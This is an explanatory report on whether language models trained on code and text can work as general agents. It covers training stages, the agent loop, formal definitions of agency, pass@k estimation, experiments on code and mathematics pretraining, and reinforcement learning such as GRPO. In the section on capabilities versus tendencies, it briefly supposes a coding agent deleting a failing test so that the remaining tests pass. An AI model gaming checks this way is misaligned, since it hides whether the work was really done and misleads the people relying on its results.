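# Can language models trained on code and text act as general agents, and how can this be tested?

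## What is a general agent, and why was it doubted that a language model could be one?

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. A general agent is a system that can reach many kinds of goals in many environments, including ones absent from its training. Developers build agents from language models, although predicting text seems to have little to do with acting. They train the models further on tasks and write software that carries out the commands the models produce. It is disputed whether this can produce a general agent or only a good imitator of the tasks in its training.

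### How developers train a language model

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words turned into numbers. In pretraining, the longest stage, it works through trillions of tokens of web pages, books, code and mathematics and learns to predict each token from the ones before it. van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook from Leiden University, write the quantity that training tries to raise as

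L = Σᵢ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁; Θ)

Here uᵢ is the token at position i, k is the number of earlier tokens the model can use, and Θ is the model's adjustable parameters. L goes up when the model gives more probability to the tokens that actually came next. Nobody has to label the data, because the correct answer is always the next token in the text. Some tokens are easy to predict (the word after "New York" is often "City"), while others, such as those in the printed output of a program, are hard to predict without working out what the program does.

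During pretraining, a language model always continues from the true text, even where its last guess was wrong. When it acts as an agent, it continues from its own output, so a wrong token becomes part of the text on which every later token depends.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text. Given a question, it may well continue with more questions. Several shorter stages then train it to carry out tasks. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole sequence for open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The larger model, with 32 billion parameters, was pretrained on 5.5 trillion tokens, then mid-trained on 100 billion tokens of selected code, mathematics, instructions and worked reasoning, then trained on 100 billion tokens of long documents. It was then fine-tuned on example solutions, trained on pairs of better and worse answers, and trained with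 reinforcement learning. The process took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 graphics processors, including roughly 47 days for the base model.

Mid-training has no standard definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses the word for any phase between pretraining and the later fine-tuning, usually smaller than pretraining and larger than fine-tuning. For agents, it supplies what pretraining lacks. Pretraining usually cuts text into pieces of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, and Singhal, Jennings and colleagues point out in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) that it contains almost no records of an agent acting. Their recipe, from the chip company NVIDIA, uses pieces of 256,000 tokens, long enough to hold most code repositories whole. About 41% of the data is real code changes and the discussion around them, 20% is repositories, and 10%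 is recorded agent runs, which contain some 30 million tool calls. So a model "trained on text" in 2026 may have been trained on a great deal of text that other agents wrote while acting.

The next step is the cold start, a short round of supervised fine-tuning on example solutions. *Apodex 1.1* (2026), which presents a system for complex professional work, removed examples in which the agent made invalid tool calls or ignored what the tools returned, so that the model would start out using tools correctly.

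According to *Learning Agentic Policy from Action Guidance* (2026), developers often put a cold start before reinforcement learning because reinforcement learning depends on a model that already succeeds now and then. The model attempts a problem, something scores the attempt, and training makes the better-scoring attempts more probable. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program does the scoring, for instance by comparing a number with the known answer or by running tests on code. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimization, samples a group of attempts at the same problem, subtracts the group's mean reward from each attempt's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation. If two of eight attempts succeed, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success gets +1.73 and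 each failure −0.58. If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the problem.

Agentic reinforcement learning applies the same idea to whole tasks, in which the model takes many actions before receiving a score. *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement* (Chen, Zong and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual setup. The reward depends on the final answer, and training ignores the tokens that came from tools, so the model learns from the text it wrote itself.

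### The agent loop

Even after training, a language model only produces tokens. The software around it, known as the scaffold or harness, turns some of those tokens into actions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this process in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent.

Suppose a user working on a web shop's code writes that the test for order totals is failing and asks for a fix. The scaffold sends the model a prompt containing general instructions, a list of the available tools, the current folder and the user's request. The model writes a few lines of reasoning and then a request to run the tests. The scaffold runs them and adds the output to the prompt, including the line "expected 90, got 110". It calls the model again with this longer prompt, and the model requests the file that computes totals. The code in that file adds the discount instead of subtracting it. The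 model requests an edit, the scaffold changes the file, and the model requests the tests again. The original test passes, but another now fails because the new line breaks on orders that have no discount. The model uses the error message to correct its edit and requests a third test run, in which every test passes. It then writes a short message to the user without requesting another tool, which ends the loop.

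The full record of such a run is a trajectory, a repeating sequence of reasoning, action and observation that continues until the run ends. In reinforcement learning terms, the model is a policy, a rule that turns the history so far into probabilities for the next action. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) note in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* that these actions are mainly generated language, whereas older systems chose from a fixed set of moves.

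The model decides what to do next and when to stop, while the scaffold executes commands, enforces permissions and manages the context, which is the text the model receives on each call. Codex resends the entire conversation with every request, but a model can take in only a limited number of tokens at once, and hundreds of tool calls may exhaust that limit. When the conversation passes a set length, Codex therefore replaces it with a shorter version. If the model needs a detail that the shorter version omits, it has to look it up again.

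A test score therefore describes a model and its scaffold together. Singhal and colleagues drew their recorded runs from more than ten scaffolds because runs from a single scaffold transfer poorly to others.

### What makes an agent general

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, give about the leanest formal definition available. An agent in their sense takes a goal and a history and returns an action. Goals can be chains of sub-goals: find the faulty line, then correct it, then get the tests to pass. The agent counts as competent up to depth n if, for every goal with at most n sub-goals in the chain,

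P(agent reaches the goal) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(the best possible agent reaches it)

where δ is the permitted rate of failure. Because the yardstick is the best possible agent, a goal that nobody could reach does not count against the system.

From this, Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent must have learned a model of its environment, meaning that anyone who could query its choices could estimate how likely each action is to lead to each result. The error in the estimate for a transition with true probability P is at most √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))). Suppose an agent handles chains of up to 201 sub-goals (n = 201), but succeeds only half as often as the best agent would (δ = 0.5). For a transition with a 50% chance, anyone could estimate the probability from the agent's choices to within about 7 percentage points. The result depends on the agent pursuing long chains, because an agent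 that aims only at the immediate result of its next action need not have learned such a model. The proof also assumes a finite, unchanging environment that the agent observes in full. A coding agent sees only the files it has opened, so the theorem does not directly apply to it.

The definition sets a standard of success and leaves open what meeting it takes. For an agent built on a language model, the repair of the web shop already calls on six abilities:

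- modelling the environment, which here means foreseeing what else will break if the function for totals changes;
- planning, or choosing an order of steps in which no step blocks or undoes another;
- tool use: picking a suitable tool, calling it in valid form and reading the result correctly;
- tracking state, so that after twenty edits the model still has right what the file now contains;
- noticing and repairing errors, as when the first edit broke a second test;
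- keeping to the goal, without drifting into a rewrite of the whole shop.

A system can be strong in one of these abilities and weak in another, and a long task will usually expose the weakness. Richens and colleagues also consider many goals in a single environment, but a general agent in the fuller sense must show the same abilities in held-out environments, whose tasks, tools and rules were absent from training. Otherwise, a system that had memorized enough solutions could be mistaken for an agent.

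All of this concerns competence, meaning what a system can do when it is set up well and tries. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) distinguishes what a system can do from what it tends to do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) measured four such tendencies, including risk aversion and giving opinions beyond one's knowledge, and found that systems with similar capabilities performed differently, in predictable ways, when their tendencies differed. If the agent in the web shop had deleted the failing test, the remaining tests would pass, but the run would not show whether the model could have fixed the bug.

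Low scores are also ambiguous, because a poor prompt or scaffold can hide an ability that the system has. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) separates having a capability from successfully showing it. Finding the setup that brings out a capability is called elicitation. Competence also doesn't establish whether a system has goals of its own. The definition that Richens and colleagues use takes the goal as an input and doesn't assume that the agent is rational, so a system could satisfy it without wanting anything.

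### Counting successes with pass@k

Language models choose their tokens partly at random, so the same model may fail a problem on one attempt and solve it on the next. Researchers therefore report pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of k attempts. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the standard way to estimate it. For each problem, draw n attempts, with n at least k, and count the c correct ones. Then

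pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

averaged over all problems. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n, so the fraction is the chance that k attempts picked from the batch are all wrong.

If a model solves a problem in 2% of attempts, its pass@1 is 2%. The chance that 64 independent attempts all fail is 0.98⁶⁴, or about 27%, so its pass@64 is about 73%. In practice, evaluators don't know the true success rate and have to estimate pass@64 from a batch of attempts. If 4 of 200 attempts are correct, the estimate is 1 − C(196, 64) / C(200, 64), or about 79%. The number of correct attempts varies between batches, but over many batches the estimates average out to the true 73%. Chen and colleagues show that putting the observed success rate p straight into 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ gives a biased estimate, which would average only about 67% in this example.

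The formula assumes that the attempts are independent draws. According to *Beyond Pass@k* (2026), some users ignore this condition by counting the test cases of a single submission as separate attempts. The 73% also depends on how the successes are spread across problems. A model that always solves 2 problems in 100 and never solves the other 98 also has a pass@1 of 2%, but its pass@64 is still 2%.

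A high pass@k is less useful than it looks, because someone has to pick out the correct attempt. The best model that Chen and colleagues tested on 164 short programming problems solved 37.7% of them with one attempt and 77.5% with at least one of a hundred attempts. When they submitted only one of the hundred, choosing the one with the highest average probability per token instead of running the tests, the model solved 44.5%.

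### Four doubts

Subbarao Kambhampati, who researches automated planning, argued in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024) that language models cannot plan on their own and that having them check their own plans makes the results worse. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, argued that errors compound, because if each token has a chance e of leaving the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is right with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. He called this "not fixable (without a major redesign)" in slides quoted in PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*. Yue and colleagues, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), concluded that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) adds no new reasoning abilities, since base models solved more problems than their trained versions when both were allowed many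 attempts at each. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, that predicting the next token is "not a goal" because "it doesn't change the world".

These doubts concern different things and need different evidence. Some of the early evidence is also old for this field. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) reported that language models "fail miserably" as autonomous planners, but it tested GPT-3 and GPT-4, which predate the wide use of RLVR and agentic reinforcement learning. In April 2026, however, Brown University (2026) reported from a lecture there that LeCun still regarded the language-model approach as essentially a dead end. Sutton has since said, in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, that language models are roughly a quarter of intelligence.

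## What does pretraining on code and mathematics contribute?

Unlike most pretraining text, code does something when a computer runs it, which gives some reason to think that a language model could learn parts of agency from predicting it. Suppose a few lines in a web shop's code set a subtotal to 100, subtract a discount of 10 and print the total. To predict the printed 90, the model has to work out what each variable holds after each line, much as an agent has to know what a file contains after each edit. Programs also show how someone broke a large task into functions that call smaller ones. Each call needs the right name and arguments, as a tool call does. Many repositories also contain tests, which specify the results that count as correct.

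Mathematics has less in common with an agent's work than code does. A worked solution has steps that depend on one another and an answer that a reader can check, but it involves no tools, and no environment responds to a wrong step.

For some years the evidence for this idea was mostly circumstantial. Models with code in their training data did better on many tasks than models without it, but the models usually also differed in size, amount of data and later training. A fair test changes only the mix of data.

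### Changing the share of code

In *To Code, or Not to Code?*, Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025) trained 64 models with 470 million or 2.8 billion parameters, which is tiny by 2026 standards. In one series, they trained six of the smaller models from scratch on 200 billion tokens each, varying the share of code from 0 to 100%. The model with 25% code had the best average on tests of reasoning in ordinary language, 3.4% above the text-only model. These percentages are relative, so a 3.4% gain would lift a score of 50 to 51.7. Reasoning scores held up until code made up three quarters of the data, and with only code they were 18.3% below the text-only model's. Scores for factual knowledge were already 3.4% lower at 25% code, and were 31% lower at 75% and 86% lower with only code.

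The order of the data affected reasoning more than the share of code did. A model trained on 200 billion tokens of code and then 200 billion tokens of mostly text scored 8.8% higher on the reasoning tests than a model trained on 400 billion tokens of text, but its score for factual knowledge works out at about 14% lower. Data quality also mattered. When Aryabumi and colleagues replaced a tenth of a code-only model's training data with synthetic Python problems that had passed formal verification, reasoning improved by 9% and programming by 45%.

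Pretraining on code therefore helped with more than coding. But the reasoning tests involved tasks such as answering questions, completing sentences and judging whether one sentence follows from another, none of which required the model to act.

Holding the total amount of data fixed also creates a problem. More code means less ordinary text, so a drop in factual knowledge may come from the missing text. Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024), in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, therefore trained two series of models with 374 million parameters. In the first, code replaced up to 90% of the text. In the second, every model saw the same 132 billion tokens of text, plus code making up as much as half of the total. They trained five models on each mix, each from a different random starting point.

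Code helped models translate English sentences into logical formulas in a test where familiar words and structures appear in new combinations. On the harder part of one version, the best-fitting line rises by about 15 percentage points between no code and all code when the total amount of training data is fixed, and by about 17 when the amount of text is fixed. Petty and colleagues found that code made almost no difference to how often the brackets in the formulas balanced, which suggests that the gain did not come merely from the formulas' resemblance to code. The models trained on more code were better at putting the right noun in the right role. This is encouraging for the idea that code prepares a model for tool calls, because a tool call needs the right arguments as well as correct punctuation.

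Arithmetic improved too, peaking at 40 to 50% code when the total amount of data was fixed. But with more code, models got worse at turning active sentences into passive ones, working out what a speaker implies, general knowledge and reasoning about fantastical stories, even in the series where the amount of text stayed the same. Petty and colleagues then looked at all the tasks in BIG-bench, a large and varied collection, except those about code. On the multiple-choice tasks, with the total fixed, a higher share of code significantly increased the differences between tasks and raised the gains on the tasks that benefited most, but had no significant effect on the mean.

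### Keeping track of what has changed

In the early experiment closest to what an agent needs, Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal (*Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models*, 2024) gave models a description of seven boxes and their contents, followed by up to twelve operations, such as moving a map from one box to another. The model had to state what each box contained at the end. Copying the first description was enough for boxes that no operation touched, so they scored those boxes separately. Llama 7B, an early open model from Meta, correctly stated the contents of 98% of the untouched boxes but only 4% of the others.

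Kim and colleagues compared open models with versions of the same models that had been further trained on code. The code versions of Llama 2 13B and 70B tracked changes better than the originals, as did the code version of a 7B DeepSeek model. Gains were slight for Llama 2 7B and Google's Gemma 8B, and once several operations affected a box, those two did no better than a strong random baseline, with or without the extra code training. The amount of code may explain part of this pattern, since DeepSeek's code model was trained on 2 trillion additional tokens and the Llama code models on 500 billion.

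Further training on mathematics helped much less than training on code. A 34-billion-parameter code model answered correctly for 45.5% of the boxes that had changed, and additional training on mathematics raised this to 47.9%. A smaller model mostly got worse after fine-tuning on mathematics.

Petty and colleagues point out that the code model in these pairs has always had more training in total, so its advantage might come mostly from the extra training. The poor results from mathematics are only weak evidence against that explanation, since Kim and colleagues concede that some of the mathematical datasets were far smaller than the code datasets. The claim that training on code improves state tracking is therefore reasonable but unproven. The task is also easier than an agent's in one respect, because the model only follows a list of changes that somebody else chose.

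### Is it the code or its structure?

If code helps, it might be because programs can be executed or because they are orderly. In *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs*, Waheed, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these two explanations by altering code in controlled ways. They collected 120,000 programming questions with answers in ten programming languages. In some copies they removed all the spaces or renamed every variable to a meaningless label. In others they had a model rewrite the program as pseudocode, a flowchart, numbered steps in plain English, or code in an invented programming language. They then fine-tuned models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on each version, for a total of 3,331 runs.

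Changing the code's structure did more harm than changing its names and comments, especially on mathematics and programming. But outside the task of writing programs, pseudocode and flowcharts often worked as well as the original code, and sometimes better, while plain-English steps generally did worst. Code with absurd comments also remained surprisingly useful. This suggests that a visible layout of loops, branches and order matters more than whether a computer could run the text. However, the experiment tested fine-tuning on models that had already been pretrained, and a small amount of pseudocode may work well on them because they already know real code. Waheed and colleagues also had another language model grade the programs instead of running them.

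Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked a similar question about pretraining in *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*. In a corpus of about 10 trillion tokens, they separated pure code (standalone programs without comments or explanations) from pages that mix code with prose, such as notebooks and question-and-answer sites. They then trained models on data that kept the mixed pages but replaced the pure code with more of everything else.

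A model with 5 billion parameters scored an average of 35.4 on programming when its training included pure code and 23.1 when it did not. But the main model scored 14% lower on mathematics when its training included pure code, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that pure code does not improve reasoning in general.

That conclusion is somewhat too strong. The 14% is a relative change, and in four other models trained as a check, removing code raised the average mathematics score by only 1.3 to 5.0 points. Some individual results reversed between models. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, the main model did 47% worse with code, while all four of the others did better with it. Removing code also left room for more mathematics in the training mix, so some of the gain may come from the extra mathematics. The experiment is good evidence about how to divide a fixed training budget, but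 much weaker evidence that code damages reasoning.

The effect of mathematics on programming is also unclear. In the main model, mathematical data raised the score on competitive programming problems from Codeforces by 37% but lowered the score on CruxEval, a test of reasoning about code, by 17%. All four other models scored higher on CruxEval with mathematical data.

Zhao and colleagues then tried to identify directly what in the data helps. They trained a simple classifier to tell code from ordinary web text and ran it on the mathematical data. It selected solutions laid out somewhat like programs, with explicit subgoals, separate cases and checks at the end. Replacing part of the other mathematics with these solutions, while keeping the total share of mathematics the same, raised the average mathematics score by 17.6% in relative terms, but programming scores fell by about 1% and scores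 on easy word problems fell by 6%. Structure is again only one possible explanation, because the selected solutions were also about five times as long as the original ones and had more steps.

This may also explain part of the disagreement with Aryabumi and colleagues, who counted formats such as Markdown and HTML as code, although those files contain a good deal of prose. If the useful material is text that alternates between explanation, code and results, this is relevant to agents, because an agent's trajectory alternates in much the same way.

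### A final stage of reasoning

None of the experiments described so far tested a model as an agent. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report from the Russian technology company Yandex, includes agent tests of an open base model at two points in its training. The model has 80 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active for any one token.

General pretraining covered 17.5 trillion tokens, including code repositories, mathematical pages and web pages about programming. Two shorter stages then lengthened the context. The last stage, a form of mid-training, used 280 billion tokens of difficult problems with long worked solutions, less than 2% of the total. *Front-Loading Reasoning*, which Yandex cites, had also explored introducing reasoning data before fine-tuning. Yandex found that spreading the reasoning examples through the general mix helped, but saving them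 for the end helped far more.

For one mathematical dataset, Yandex extracted about 980 million problems from web pages and kept about one million, mostly of competition difficulty. The pages seldom included a reliable answer, so Yandex had a model solve each problem eight times and kept the solutions that gave the most common answer, provided at least half of the attempts agreed on it. For programming problems, it ran the solutions against tests. Leaving out solutions longer than 8,000 tokens substantially reduced performance on hard problems.

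Scores rose sharply during this stage, but some of the gain reflects how the model was prompted. On the 2026 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the base model's pass@32 rose from 33.3% to 96.7%. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, pass@5 rose from 37.1% to 80.9% when the prompt contained only the problem. With one worked example in the prompt, the earlier checkpoint reached 63.1% and the later one 69.0%. When each checkpoint gets the prompt that suits it better, the gain shrinks from 44 points to a still large 18, so much of the original gap came from elicitation.

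The difference narrows further after a cold start, in which Yandex fine-tuned both checkpoints on the same example solutions. The later checkpoint then led by 3.8 points on HMMT, another mathematics competition, and by 6.6 on Codeforces. These figures count single attempts, so they are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, but they suggest that a cold start can provide some of the benefit of the reasoning stage.

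For the agent tests, both checkpoints again went through an identical cold start:

| Test (one attempt) | What it involves | Before the stage | After the stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | repairing real software projects | 31.0% | 54.2% |
| VitaBench | dealing with users and services | 15.7% | 23.6% |
| DeepPlanning, travel | planning trips | 15.8% | 20.8% |
| Tau2 | dealing with users and services | 69.1% | 73.8% |
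| DeepPlanning, shopping | planning purchases | 26.7% | 29.2% |
| BFCL | calling functions correctly | 67.8% | 69.2% |

Every score went up, by far the most on SWE-bench Verified. The model in the left column, which had general pretraining and a cold start but no special stage for reasoning, still repaired nearly a third of the faults.

The 23-point gain on SWE-bench Verified reflects the combined training, so the table doesn't prove that mathematics and programming puzzles make better agents. Yandex describes the released model's last stage as one for reasoning and agentic interaction, and the data included tool-use trajectories, some of them from software engineering. The small gain on BFCL is at least consistent with the idea that calling a function in valid form was no longer the main difficulty, and that the later checkpoint was better at deciding what to call and why.

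### Turning finished work into trajectories

People publish their finished code but rarely the steps that led to it, so developers of mid-training data have to find another source for those steps. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reconstructed them from about 300,000 finished repositories in *Understanding by Reconstruction*.

Given a small calculator project with one file for arithmetic and another that runs a demonstration, a language model first writes the request that might have led to it, then a plan that puts the arithmetic file first because the other depends on it. For each file, the model writes some reasoning, calls a tool to read any file it needs, and calls another tool to write the new one. The model simulates all these steps and can easily invent file contents, so Zeng and colleagues replaced the output of every read and write with the real text from the repository.

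They also made a second version with better reasoning. For each step of reasoning, a model proposed two alternatives, and they kept an alternative if it made the real code more probable:

z* = arg max log P(x | z)

Here x is the code in the repository and z is the reasoning that comes before it. The search was repeated three times. In the version with the search, the average repository of about 4,900 tokens became a trajectory of about 12,100 tokens. As in agentic reinforcement learning, training ignored the tool outputs.

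Zeng and colleagues ran an unusually well-controlled comparison with raw code. They continued the pretraining of an open Llama model with 8 billion parameters for 20 billion tokens. Only 12% of the data differed between runs, and it held either the raw repositories, the trajectories, or the trajectories with improved reasoning. On APTBench, which tests separate agent skills such as planning a repair or choosing a tool call, the averages were 29.0 for raw code, 30.1 for the plain trajectories and 29.7 for the improved ones. Of the 164 short programming problems that Chen and colleagues introduced, the models solved 57, 60 and 61, respectively.

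These gains are small and uneven. With the plain trajectories, scores for planning a software repair rose from 37.0 to 40.7, but scores for writing an open-ended research plan fell from 16.1 to 13.4, and to 10.4 with the improved reasoning. In the method's favour, the model got its slight advantage from fewer repositories, since a trajectory takes more tokens than the code it reconstructs. But the reasoning came from a newer and larger model, so the 8-billion-parameter model being trained may have learned as much from that model's explanations as from the trajectory format.

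A further limit of reconstruction is that it supplies the order of the work and the reasons for it, but not recovery from real errors. Every write in these trajectories produces the final, correct file, so they contain no examples of a failed test followed by a repair. In the web shop example, the trajectory would show an agent subtracting the discount correctly the first time.

Running agents in working environments can fill that gap, but it takes more resources. Yandex generated small software environments with databases and tools, in which an agent has to find, create, update and delete records. A strong model needed about 13 steps on average for the easy tasks and 27 for the hard ones, and its pass@4 on the hard ones was only 32%. Yandex collected four trajectories for each task, 7 billion tokens in total. Adding new domains improved results more than adding similar tasks in existing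 domains, which suggests that developers who want a general agent benefit more from varying the tasks than from increasing their number.

To create training data for search, Yandex used a program that started from a web page and moved from one person, place or thing to a related one, through as many as ten links. A model then wrote a single question that an agent could answer only by retracing the chain. Training on about a billion tokens of such searches raised the score on BrowseComp-Plus, a test of search agents, by about 3 points. Yandex also used a cheaper method, which turns existing text about multistep procedures into tool calls, and reused trajectories from its own reinforcement learning.

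For software engineering, it followed *daVinci-Dev* (2026), an earlier mid-training recipe, and combined agent trajectories with examples made without an agent loop. This data added 7 points on an internal test of single steps and 3 points on a software engineering evaluation. The 3-point gain is much smaller than the 23 points in the table above, but the two figures come from different experiments, so one can't attribute the difference to mathematics and code.

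### Reasoning without tools

Yandex trained one checkpoint that comes closer to settling the question. It went through the reasoning stage without any tool-use data. Yandex then gave it the same agentic cold start as a base model from Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba. The checkpoint did substantially worse than Qwen's model on most agent tests. When Yandex added tool-use trajectories to pretraining, the gap narrowed substantially, and its model matched or beat Qwen's on some tasks.

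The comparison with Qwen's model is hard to interpret because that model differs from Yandex's in its architecture and in all of its data, so the deficit could have many causes. The comparison between two versions of Yandex's own model is more informative, and the version with tool-use data was the better agent. Yandex reports no figures for either comparison. It also doesn't report a comparison between the checkpoint without tool-use data and one that skipped the reasoning stage, which would show what mathematics and programming problems contribute by themselves.

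Yandex's last experiment tested whether the difference persisted through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Yandex gave base models pretrained with and without agent data the same cold start on example solutions, then trained both with RLVR. The model with agent data trained more stably and reached a higher final level, though Yandex again published no numbers. The cold start had therefore not made up for the missing agent data. A plausible reason is that a model that has seen many trajectories succeeds more often at the start, which gives RLVR more to reinforce.

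## What does reinforcement learning add?

After pretraining and the cold start, a model completes some tasks some of the time, and reinforcement learning makes it succeed more often. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning also gives the model new abilities. If it does, practice on tasks could take an agent beyond what it learned from text and recorded trajectories.

### How a reward changes the model

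In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), training tries to raise the average reward

J(θ) = E[r(x, y)], with x drawn from D and y from π_θ(· | x)

Here x is a problem from the training set D, y is the answer written by the model π with parameters θ, and r is 1 if the checking program accepts the answer and 0 if it doesn't. J is therefore the model's pass@1 on the training problems. A problem the model solves once in a hundred attempts adds almost nothing to J.

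The checking program returns only a score, which doesn't indicate which tokens should have been different. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the dominant algorithm in this field according to *Escaping the Verifier* (2025), gets around this by comparing attempts. The model writes G attempts at the same problem, and attempt i receives the reward Rᵢ. Its advantage is

Âᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R₁, …, R_G)) / std(R₁, …, R_G)

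In the earlier example, this calculation gave +1.73 to each of the two successes in eight attempts and −0.58 to each failure. In general, if a share p of the attempts succeeds, each success gets √((1 − p)/p) and each failure gets −√(p/(1 − p)), so attempts with rare outcomes change the model most. A single success in eight gets +2.65. If the model succeeds seven times in eight, each success gets only +0.38, while the one failure gets −2.65.

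Every token in an attempt receives that attempt's advantage. Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning*, give the next step. For each token, the algorithm computes the ratio ρ between its probability under the updated model and its probability under the model that wrote the attempt. Training then raises the average of

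min(ρÂ, clip(ρ, 1 − ε_low, 1 + ε_high) Â)

The clip function keeps the ratio between two limits, which Chen, Qin and colleagues set at 0.8 and 1.28. For example, if a token had a probability of 10%, there is no further gain in training from raising it above 12.8% if the token came from a successful attempt, or from lowering it below 8% if it came from a failed one. The limits stop one batch of attempts from changing the model too much. The model then writes a new batch, and the process repeats.

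When all eight attempts fail, the model learns nothing, and this happens often with hard problems. A model that solves a problem in 2% of attempts will fail all eight 85% of the time, and one that solves it in 0.1% of attempts will fail all eight more than 99% of the time.

*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) tested models on problems that required four string operations in a row, such as rotating a word and then shifting its letters. Reinforcement learning alone stayed below 3% accuracy, although it had twice the token budget of the version with a supervised warm-up. The warm-up brought the model to about 40% on one set of problems and 48% on another, and reinforcement learning then raised these to about 50% and 61%.

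Chen, Qin and colleagues use hints to help a model learn from hard problems. They train one copy of the model to split problems into sub-questions. When the other copy does badly on a problem, it tries again with the sub-questions and is then trained to write the correct solutions without them. Such hints raised pass@k, which suggests that the model had the necessary knowledge but often failed to combine it.

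### One reward for many actions

In agentic reinforcement learning, an attempt is a whole trajectory, and the reward usually comes at the end. In the web shop example, the agent first made an edit that broke a second test, then corrected it. Because the trajectory succeeded, plain GRPO gives every token the model wrote the same positive advantage, including the tokens in the faulty edit. Working out which actions led to the reward is called credit assignment.

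GRPO can still learn something useful because it compares trajectories. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) shows that GRPO favours any pattern that is more common among the successes than among the failures. Suppose two of eight trajectories succeed, and both successes and three of the six failures ran the tests before finishing. The advantages of those five trajectories add up to about +1.7, so running the tests becomes more probable. If one success and four failures rewrote a whole file instead of one line, their advantages add up to about −0.6, so rewriting the file becomes less probable even though it appeared in a success. But longer trajectories contain more patterns unrelated to the outcome, so GRPO needs more trajectories to distinguish these from the useful ones.

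One remedy is to reward individual turns. *Learning to Correct* (Ildiz, Gozeten and colleagues, 2026) studies this with a model that gets several attempts at a problem and is told after each one whether it was right. Rewarding each attempt only for its own result puts too much weight on the early attempts, so the paper multiplies each attempt's reward by the estimated chance that all later attempts would fail. Suppose the model gets two attempts, and the second succeeds 60% of the time when the first has failed. Success on the first attempt then gets a weight of 0.4, because the model would often have succeeded on the second attempt anyway. On competition mathematics, this method gave the highest rate of success within two attempts, mostly because the model became better at correcting its first answer.

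Another method, GiGPO, compares actions taken from the same situation in different trajectories. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, tested it on FrozenLake, a game where the agent crosses a grid to reach a goal. Limited to a quarter of the usual number of turns, a 4-billion-parameter model reached the goal in at least one of eight attempts on 38.4% of maps after GiGPO and 28.7% after GRPO. On BFCL, the function-calling test, the figures were 3.4% and 2.5%. Many trajectories pass through the same position on a small grid, but two agents repairing a program will seldom arrive at exactly the same files and history.

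Zhu and colleagues also had a strong language model grade each action, but even that didn't provide reliable supervision on every task. Where grading does work, the results still depend on the model's earlier training. *ProRAG* (2026) rewards each step of a multistep search. Versions of its model that skipped a round of fine-tuning on highly graded trajectories began with lower rewards and never caught up.

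### Training an agent to plan trips

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) shows most clearly which choices matter in practice. The researchers trained models on TravelPlanner, in which an agent uses six search tools to plan an itinerary. A plan succeeds only if it passes every check, including that it fits the user's budget and preferences and that every flight and hotel is in the database.

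Wu and colleagues generated over 10,000 travel requests, each built around a trip that the database could supply. A stronger model attempted 5,000 of them, and 1,198 of its successful trajectories, averaging 9.2 tool calls, served as the cold-start training data. GRPO then trained the model on 1,000 other requests, with eight attempts at each. The last column of the table gives the best result from four ways of setting the reward.

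| Parameters | Before training | After the cold start | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.0% | 6.9% | 34.9% |
| 3 billion | 0.0% | 12.2% | 49.9% |
| 7 billion | 0.1% | 19.7% | 62.8% |

Kimi K2.5, a far larger model without this training, succeeded less than 15% of the time. This comparison shows how much practice on one kind of task can help, but it is weak evidence about general ability.

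The choice of reward had a fairly small effect. Rewarding only complete success scored 1.1 to 3.3 points below the best alternative at each model size. The two smaller models did best with a curriculum that gave partial credit early on and later rewarded only complete success. For the largest model, partial credit throughout was best and the curriculum was worst, at 57.0%. Partial credit can help early in training because it distinguishes better plans from worse ones when all eight have failed.

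The difficulty of the requests had a much larger effect. The 3-billion-parameter model reached a success rate of 25.9% when trained on 1,000 hard requests, compared with 45.3% for easy requests and 49.9% for a mixture. Wu and colleagues attribute the poor result to the rarity of successful trajectories. Doubling the mixture to 2,000 requests raised the success rate only to 50.8%.

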